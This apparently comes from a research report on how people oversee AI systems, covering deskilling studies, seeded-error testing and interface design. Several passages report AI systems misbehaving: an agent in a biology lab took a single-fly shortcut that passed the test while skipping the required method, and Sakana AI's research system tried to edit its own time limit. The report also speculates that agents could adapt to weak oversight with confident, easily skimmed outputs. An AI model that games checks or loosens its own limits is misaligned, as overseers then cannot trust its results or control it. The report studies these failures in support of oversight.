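Failure training and forecasting courses don't teach people to care about the result or to choose well between competing goods. *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, proposes exercises to develop moral dispositions. In one, a group identifies the values its members share. In another, it starts from a decision about a particular case and asks whether everyone could follow the same rule. In a third, it discusses a case where following an agreed rule might do harm. The third is meant to develop practical judgement, which the paper calls prudence. Scantamburlo and colleagues say the exercises won't overcome the limits of operators' cognitive abilities, so they are unlikely to help the diligent radiologist read scans.

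The groups may also reach doubtful conclusions. In an illustration from medicine, a team starts with the rule that doctors should disclose when a diagnosis comes from an AI tool, then refines it so that doctors disclose this only if they fully agree with the tool. A doctor with some doubts about the diagnosis would then not tell the patient that it came from the tool, although she seems to have more reason than most to know. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that groups can reach different conclusions, because they want to improve how people deliberate. That aim is reasonable, but it means an employer can't judge the exercise by whether people enjoyed the discussion or reached agreement.

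*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports three pilots of the method during 2024. Participants first thought alone about an AI system and wrote down risks or recommendations in a small space on a worksheet. Then they sat in a circle, and each read out what they had written, without comment, while the others took notes. Everyone then picked a recommendation someone else had made. The practice comes from how early monastic communities made decisions, and it gives quiet people the same hearing as confident ones.

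The longest pilot took four hours and involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan. They discussed an AI assistant that the company was already testing to answer questions about company policies and projects. One person worried that colleagues would talk to each other less. Many agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant's quality. The company used a report of the results in developing the assistant further. In an anonymous questionnaire, participants rated the exercise an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection.

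The other pilots lasted 90 minutes each and left out the final group discussion. In one, twenty people at a research workshop considered an AI tutor at a fictional university, and tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest that they were less engaged because the tutor wouldn't affect them. In another, fifteen students discussed a similar tutor as people who might have to use it, and often wrote in the first person. One said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, whereas the group chose shared concerns such as privacy.

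Crafa and Scantamburlo conclude that the exercises "can be effective in activating moral dispositions". The pilots show that people took the exercises seriously and that those who filled in the questionnaire liked them. The pilots don't show any effect on oversight, because there was no comparison group and nobody measured how participants later supervised an AI system. The researchers also ran the sessions themselves. Crafa and Scantamburlo say that virtue grows gradually and that the exercises should be a regular practice, so by their account a single session shouldn't achieve much.

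Listening closely may be the part of the exercises most useful to an overseer. Several participants found it hard to write down what others had said without reducing it to keywords. A doctor who reduces a patient's explanation to keywords can lose the detail that shows the AI system's score is wrong. An employer could test whether the exercises help by giving them every month to a randomly chosen half of its teams and counting how many well-founded concerns each half raised about its AI systems over the following year.

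### What experienced users do differently

Most overseers learn mainly by doing the job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more than new users, as described earlier, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is one stretch of work the agent does in response to a message.

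Part of the rise in interruptions may have nothing to do with judgement. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing the request, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. The two groups also include different people. Those whose early sessions went badly may have stopped using the agent, and those who stayed may give it harder tasks.

Even if experience causes people to interrupt more, we can't tell from the rates alone whether they have become more skilled. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 turns go wrong. The figures in the table are invented, except for the total number of interruptions.

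| User | Interruptions | Faulty turns stopped | Sound turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Experienced, no better at telling faulty turns from sound ones | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Experienced and better at telling them apart | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Experienced but interrupting at random | 90 | 4 or 5 | 85 or 86 |

Anthropic's figures are consistent with every row. To choose between the rows, someone would have to examine the turns and judge which ones deserved an interruption. The rate also depends on how good the agent is. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been just as careful as before and had less to correct.

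Automatic approval is equally ambiguous. An engineer may have learned the valuable habit of using it for throwaway prototypes and switching it off when the agent can reach customer data, or may have become lax and use it for everything. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to worry, since developers of safety-critical systems seemed, if anything, less careful than others. Anthropic's data seem to show users moving from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, which could be an improvement for some and a loss for others.

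Experience with feedback looks more promising. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught many more hidden defects in the second round, after seeing some results from the first. Practice may explain part of that gain, but the result suggests that an engineer might learn more from finding out about two defects he missed than from another hundred sessions without feedback.

### Testing overseers with seeded errors

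An employer can place known mistakes among the system's real outputs to test its overseers and give them the feedback they lack. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards whether she caught them. The radiologist described earlier gets about one clear lesson every two working weeks. One known mistake each day, with the answer and an explanation at the end of the shift, would give her ten more in the same period.

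Suppose she catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, a score of 80%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, so her true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. If a colleague would catch 70% in the long run and she would catch 80%, he will score at least as well as she does on a test of 50 errors about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the hospital would need to test each of them on about 290 errors. It shouldn't use a small test to decide which of two good radiologists gets the senior post.

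A small test can still identify people who are much too weak, especially if it includes correct outputs, since anyone can catch all 50 errors by rejecting everything. The diligent senior radiologist, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct results, would typically catch 30 of the 50 errors (60%, give or take 14 percentage points). If the test also contained 500 correct scans, he would wrongly change about 25 of them (5%, give or take about 2 points). That is far above the 1.2% limit worked out earlier for a tool that errs on 2% of scans. The hospital would therefore learn from one test that his audit does more harm than good, though it would know his catch rate only roughly.

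People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the test can overstate how many of the tool's own mistakes a radiologist catches if it adds too many errors. If the tool misreads 1% of scans and the hospital adds 50 errors to 1,000 of its outputs, nearly 6% of what she sees is wrong. Adding one error to every 100 scans would only double the error rate, but at 50 scans a day she would need 100 working days, or about five months, to see 50 added errors. A hospital that mainly wants to train her may prefer the higher rate, since the extra errors also keep her alert, but it shouldn't treat the resulting score as her performance on an ordinary day.

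Seeded errors must also be safe and fair. A false result must never reach a patient's record, so the software has to reveal it before the report goes out. Staff should know in advance that tests happen, though not which outputs are tests. If they discover secret tests, they may try to spot the tests instead of the tool's mistakes.

The most serious limit of these tests is that somebody has to think of each error in advance. A hospital can test radiologists on calcium deposits and scans blurred by movement because it knows that these confuse its tool, but it can't test them on mistakes that the tool will start to make after next year's update. A high score is therefore good evidence that a radiologist catches familiar errors, but weak evidence about new ones. The hospital can narrow this gap by adding every real miss to the test as it is found, along with failures that other hospitals report.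 It also has to retire old cases, because a radiologist who sees the same 50 scans every year may remember the answers.

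## How reliance on AI weakens the overseer's skills

A radiologist may do well on a test of seeded errors in her first year with an AI tool and badly in her fifth, because the tool has taken over the work that kept her in practice. Researchers call this deskilling, a term that also covers people who never acquire a skill because a system does the work that would have taught it to them.

### Bainbridge's argument

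The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem decades before today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers controlled the process and people stood by to take over. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An operator needs skill to tell that an automated system has gone wrong and to take over from it.
2. People keep a skill by using it, and the knowledge behind it develops only through use and feedback.
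3. Automation removes most of the occasions for using it.
4. So an operator who only monitors becomes less able to take over.
5. She usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal running.

Better automation leaves the operator less prepared. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training operators.

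Lisanne Bainbridge gave the example of changing a setting in a plant. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, but an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only monitored for years may overshoot in the same way. He also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. An engineer who takes over a half-finished database change from a coding agent has the same difficulty if he hasn't written such code for a year, because when his next command fails, either he or the agent may have caused it.

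The third step depends on how people use the system. A radiologist still practises on every patient if she reads the whole scan before she looks at the tool's marks, but not if she looks only at the marked regions. The skill weakens when an overseer hands over the work, which she can sometimes avoid doing.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and losing confidence

Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have their skills. This is worse for an employer than experts getting rusty, because a refresher course can help a rusty expert but not a novice who never learned the skills. The employer may also take longer to notice the problem, because there is no earlier record to compare the novice with.

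Confidence can change separately from skill. An overseer who has kept her skill but lost confidence in it will accept outputs she could have corrected. One whose skill fades while her confidence stays the same is more dangerous, because she won't ask for help. Bainbridge pointed out that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), some developers said they felt less confident working on their own with new technologies that AI had helped them use. Their doubts may have been justified, since other developers described their own understanding as superficial.

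### AI agents and the feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations and build up knowledge. They then judge the agent's work by shortcuts, such as how fluent its explanation sounds. Novices may never learn the underlying task. Experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

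The evidence that reliance on AI weakens overseers' skills is mostly indirect. It comes from research on older automation, studies of chatbots, developers' own accounts of boredom, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The weaker connectivity may only show that those people were doing less of the writing. None of this evidence measures whether people who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer errors than they did at the start.

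Mitchell and colleagues also argue that weak oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make the next overseer less careful, and developers then use her approvals in the next round of training.

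Some invented figures show how a tired overseer could end up rewarding a confident tone more than correct work. Suppose a careful overseer approves 85% of correct work and 15% of faulty work, so being correct raises an agent's approval rate by 70 percentage points. A tired overseer approves 88% of correct work and 80% of faulty work, so being correct adds only 8 points. If a confident tone adds 10 points with either overseer, the careful one still rewards correctness far more than tone, but the tired one rewards tone slightly more.

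This loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential". It depends on developers treating approval as proof of success, and they can break it by independently checking a sample of approved work. Developers are also increasingly replacing human feedback with feedback from AI systems, according to Mitchell and colleagues, who see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the systems. But this change would also weaken the loop.

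### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. Because the tool was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its arrival with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, performed both sets.

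Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 22.4% of patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. This is the only study in which *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

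The tool may not have caused the whole fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas. This explanation is supported by the results from days when the tool was on. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier 28.4%, although trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials overstated the benefit, because they compared AI with doctors whom it had already made less careful. They also acknowledge that the largest falls occurred in centres that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

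It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas found hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about half.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record than an adenoma, but it depends on judging size by eye.

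| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: an adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days between AI days) |
| Norway, experienced: a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was removed) |
| Norway, less experienced: a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was removed) |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. But their margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

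Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the effect may disappear once the tool is gone. If so, the doctors had probably not lost their skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the tool, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling.

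Two other studies are more reassuring, though neither is conclusive. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

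### Learning a programming library

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find faults in code, read code and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because overseers of AI-written code need them.

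Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the other group about seven times in ten. The sample was small, so the true effect could be small or very large. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors. People without AI probably learned to do this during the tasks, when they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

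The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use. The twelve people who increasingly let the assistant write or repair their code averaged about 33%. Another twelve, who asked it to explain its code or asked only about concepts, averaged about 69%, much like the people without AI. This does not prove that asking for explanations helps, because more curious or able people may ask more questions anyway.

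Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial did not measure whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people even less to think about. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Developers often say that AI teaches them things. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some had learned new skills. But Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Developers therefore most need their own judgement when they use an agent in an unfamiliar field, where they have had the least chance to develop it.

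### Moral deskilling

Overseers may also lose practice in making moral decisions. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, starts from the way machines made the practical skills of machinists and artisans less valuable in the twentieth century. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character.
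2. They acquire moral skills through practice.
3. New technologies can take away the occasions for practice.
4. So these technologies can weaken people's character as well as their skills.

Shannon Vallor argues that people can lose moral skills when technology takes away their chances to practise them, which she calls moral deskilling. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, applies the idea to AI that makes decisions for people. In a hospital, for example, software might decide which patient is scanned next. A radiologist who no longer weighs one patient's risk against another's delay may find it harder to notice when the software gets that balance wrong.

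Vallor thinks technology could build moral skills instead of weakening them, and she observes that automation also created new skills in engineering and office work. The scanner software could leave close cases to the radiologist and later show her what happened to the patient who waited, which she rarely learns now. She might then become better at these decisions than she was before. Vallor doubts that markets and culture currently push technology in that direction, so she thinks people may have to intervene.

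This is an argument about what could happen. The effect would be hard to measure because people disagree about which patient should have waited, whereas researchers can count missed adenomas. Each year, a hospital could at least ask staff to explain their choices in difficult cases and check whether they still notice the considerations they used to.

### Whether an overseer needs the practitioner's skills

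An overseer may not need to be able to do the system's job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* holds that once people can't do the work unaided, their oversight amounts to no more than signing off. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require less. They think an overseer must be able to test an output beyond checking that it looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when a task should stop. For example, a developer doesn't have to remember a programming language's syntax, but does have to understand what the code must never do.

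Lin and colleagues are right about tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An engineer can check that a list is alphabetical without knowing how to write a sorting program. But a radiologist can't check a report of "no bleed" without searching the scan for bleeds, which requires the practitioner's skill.

People may learn one skill by practising a different one. Shen and Tamkin's quiz did not test code writing, but the people who had written code by hand did better at finding faults in code. Overseers may therefore need a good deal of practice writing code, even if their job never requires it.

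Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold. They don't measure such a threshold, and a gradual decline seems just as likely for a task like reading scans.

### Skills that are no longer needed

Losing a skill does not always matter, and few people regret that engineers can't use slide rules. But an overseer can need a skill even when the AI system never breaks down. If a hospital's AI tool were always on, its doctors would never have to work without it, yet they could still need their skills to oversee it.

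In an invented example, a tool misses 50 of every 1,000 bleeds, and a radiologist catches 30 of those. Without the tool, she would find 900 of the 1,000. After years of relying on it, she catches only 25 of its misses and would find only 800 bleeds without it. If the tool is out of service 1% of the time, her weaker skill leads to about one extra missed bleed per 1,000 during outages and about five while the tool is working, so planning only for outages would overlook most of the harm.

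Deskilling is rarely a good reason to give up a tool. On the same figures, the weakened radiologist and the tool together miss about 27 bleeds in 1,000, while she missed 100 alone at her best. If she had kept her skill, they would miss about 21. That improvement is worth some practice time, but it is smaller than the improvement from using the tool.

### Unaided work, rotation and protected training

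Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that isn't practical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The World Economic Forum article compares this with the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and says institutions should be responsible for it rather than relying on individuals' good intentions.

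The Polish study is a reason for caution about this remedy. After the doctors began using AI, they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps unaided work, like other practice, needs feedback to maintain skill.

Working without AI can also harm the people who rely on the work. At the error rates in the knee study, working alone one day in ten would add about nine wrong diagnoses per 1,000. A hospital can avoid most of this harm by having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the tool's, then compare the two before she signs the report. She gets practice and quick feedback, and the patient still benefits from the tool. This takes more time, so the hospital may want to do it only for a sample of scans.

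Employers can also rotate people between jobs, for instance by having an engineer supervise agents for three weeks and write code in the fourth. This should reduce boredom as well as maintain skill, but frequent changes take time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who returns to an agent's project after a week away needs similar time to catch up.

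Novices have the strongest claim to protected time, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. An employer could provide it without banning AI by having trainees attempt a task and fix their own errors before they ask an AI assistant to explain what they don't understand. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so their results fit a rule that people learn the basics before they get the tool. Those results don't show what happens to someone who has the tool from the first day, and the Polish training study, with six doctors, is too small to settle that.

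Protected training delays work only slightly when AI saves little time, as in the programming trial, but the delay grows as agents get faster. An employer who pays for the training may also lose the engineer to a competitor that didn't. Hospitals and software firms may therefore train too few novices unless professional bodies or regulators require the training.

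## Interfaces that support the overseer's judgement

An employer can also change what overseers see, and in what order. If a radiologist must enter her own reading before the software shows her the tool's, she has to search the scan herself even when she is busy. Designers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise just accept the output. A confidence score can also show her where to look hardest, and an undo button can make her less afraid to intervene.

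### Making people think first

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

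Some people saw each suggestion immediately, along with an explanation. Others had to think first, in one of three ways: they answered alone and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The table gives the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing step first |
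|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, though a difference that small could be chance. If it is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the system errs. If a system is wrong on 250 outputs in 1,000, forcing would lead people to correct about 48 more errors but wrongly reject about 38 more correct outputs. If it is wrong on 20 in 1,000, those numbers would be about 4 and 49, so forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 13 or so times the harm of a false override.

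The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but judging first seems the best choice for an overseer. It keeps her in practice and records what she thought before the system could influence her, whereas a delay gives her time to think without making her use it.

The less people liked and trusted a design, the better they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses an interface by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose badly.

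Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from forcing depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient to remove by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the others. The gap appeared in the share who got both choices right, which rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

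### Questioning an AI system's plan

Many AI agents show the user a plan before they start work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing steps help people judge such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step.

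One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth just reviewed the plan and draft. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the task more demanding. Doing both may have added nothing or even done harm. But users rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

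The assumption questions may have succeeded partly because they included a wrong option among the answers, and people can't answer such a question correctly without reading the plan. People who answered them also changed their minds more often about whether the work was ready to use, but this effect was small (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, but dropouts left 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, so those who stayed in the assumptions group may have been more patient than average.

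The drafts always followed the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing steps would help an engineer whose agent writes a sensible plan and then doesn't follow it.

Each of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but an overseer may see the same question thousands of times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing step can improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. An employer could check for this by reading a sample of the answers every month.

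### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help an overseer find errors if she checks its reasons and rejects the output when they are bad. But people often seem to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied 308 people who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

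An explanation is most useful when it makes an output quicker to check. If a tool outlines the patch it flagged as a bleed, the radiologist can look at it and decide that it is calcium. But if the tool misses a bleed, it outlines nothing, so she gets no help catching the more dangerous mistake.

Explaining how a system works in general may be safer than arguing for each output, since it helped estate agents and finance professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* judge their own ability. The paper gives the example of a loan officer who learns that the system relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She may then realise that she judges new clients less well than she had assumed. The explanations did not change how people made their own predictions. In other studies the paper cites, explanations sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no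 difference and sometimes made it worse.

Confidence scores also have a mixed record. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that they helped people trust an AI system at the right times but did not improve their decisions. In one version of the meal task, people who were told how confident the system was whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who had only the explanation. A low score gives an overseer reason to look again, but this helps only if she can see something the system missed.

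### Choosing which cases to review

Confidence scores may be more useful for choosing which cases an overseer reviews. Suppose a tool misreads 20 of 1,000 scans and the senior radiologist has time to audit 200. A random sample of 200 would contain about four errors. If the 200 scans with the lowest confidence contain 12, she sees three times as many. Errors also make up 6% of the scans she reviews instead of 2%, which should make her less likely to miss each one.

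The other eight errors never reach her, and they are the ones the tool was most confident about. She could instead review the 150 least confident scans and a random 50 from the rest. If the 150 contain 11 errors, she misses one that she would have seen before, and the random sample adds back about half an error on average. In return, she can notice if the tool starts misreading scans it is confident about. If an update made it misread 10% of those scans, her random 50 would contain about five of the new errors, while the list of least confident scans would contain none.

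### Stopping and undoing

Being able to stop or reverse a decision changes how much evidence an overseer needs before she intervenes. In the earlier example, she should override only on evidence stronger than 9 to 1. Suppose she can also hold the report for ten minutes while a colleague looks at it, and a needless hold does a tenth of the harm of a false override. She should then hold the report when the evidence is stronger than about 0.9 to 1. Holding it also takes less courage than overriding, because nobody minds a ten-minute delay much.

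Being able to undo an agent's actions reduces the harm of letting a bad one through, so an engineer can reasonably check fewer actions. The engineer can restore a deleted file if somebody notices while there is still a backup, but can't take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger.

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a stop button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They think an overseer can intervene effectively only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and has enough control over it. The designers of the agents they studied had put more effort into ways of intervening than into helping users understand what the agent was doing. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

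### Agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh base much of this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The fieldwork shows what people had to know to catch a failure, though it can't show how often agents fail.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Anyone who checked only the answer would have approved a method that fails whenever the chosen fly is unusual.

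Reviewing an agent's work after it has finished, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, can take longer than the task justifies. They describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Reading an agent's summary of its own reasoning is quicker, but the summary may be incomplete or false.

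The team didn't monitor the agent while it worked, but the lead researcher had a quick check that could be used for real-time monitoring. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the lines rise and fall together, the analysis has already gone wrong.

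A glance at the plot is enough to catch that mistake, but not some others. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right. The researcher knew about this danger because he knew the data and both languages. The plot helped him apply that expertise, but someone without it would have learned much less from the same picture.

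Steering means setting instructions and limits before the agent starts. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test of the agent. An overseer who just wants the work done doesn't have this worry, but if she has to spell out every step, she might as well do the work herself. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

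Limits work only if the agent can't change them. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When some of the system's experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### An inventory of measures

Mitchell and colleagues group ways to support people who oversee agents into six kinds. Their position paper proposes these measures without testing them, but other research is relevant to some of them.

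| Kind of measure | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; asking which assumption an approval rests on | Short experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues found less overreliance |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing related changes together; automatic checks | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands; developers who inspect diffs report fewer unexamined approvals |
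| Behavioural monitoring | Seeded errors; tracking whether people ask for more evidence when stakes rise | Seeded errors can measure how many errors people catch; tracking requests for evidence is a new proposal |
| Training and exercises | Practice without AI; learning to notice one's own fatigue | Seeing a system fail made people check more; the Polish doctors' results give reason to doubt that unaided work is enough |
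| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Indirect: attention fades during long watches |
| Role design | Keeping overseers separate from people who gain from approval; dropping output targets | Indirect: some kinds of accountability reduced errors |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, but no experiment in the table tests a combination on people who have supervised agents for months. The result for people who answered both kinds of question about a plan suggests that more measures aren't always better.

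Some measures test the agent as well. An employer could ask an agent to summarise a file that somebody has deliberately deleted, and see whether it admits that it can't. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which might show that it is adapting to weak oversight. Nobody has yet shown that this check would work, and the messages may also change because tired overseers ask for shorter ones.

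Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as fuller logs and clearer explanations, help only people who can still assess what they see, and that no interface can remove the fatigue caused by an overly long session. They are responding to the objection to the inventory that such tools will solve the problem.

### What overseers ask for

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) consulted overseers directly in four workshops. Each workshop had three participants with experience of marking students' work in psychology or computer science. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Then they designed an interface on paper.

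Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and later decided it would be better to concentrate on some answers, such as those with full marks, zero marks or a score just below the pass mark. One participant looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and had a better experience than colleagues who mostly took marks away.

All four groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers. Three wanted to see how certain the AI was, and several people wanted to know how it had reached its marks. Some groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it drew them back into marking everything. This makes sense, but if marks take effect unless someone objects, the record no longer shows which answers anybody looked at.

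Participants also wanted company, so one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' oddest answers with other markers, and another added a dancing penguin. The penguin may make a dull job more pleasant, but Faas and colleagues warn that giving an AI system human or animal features could make people rely on it too much.

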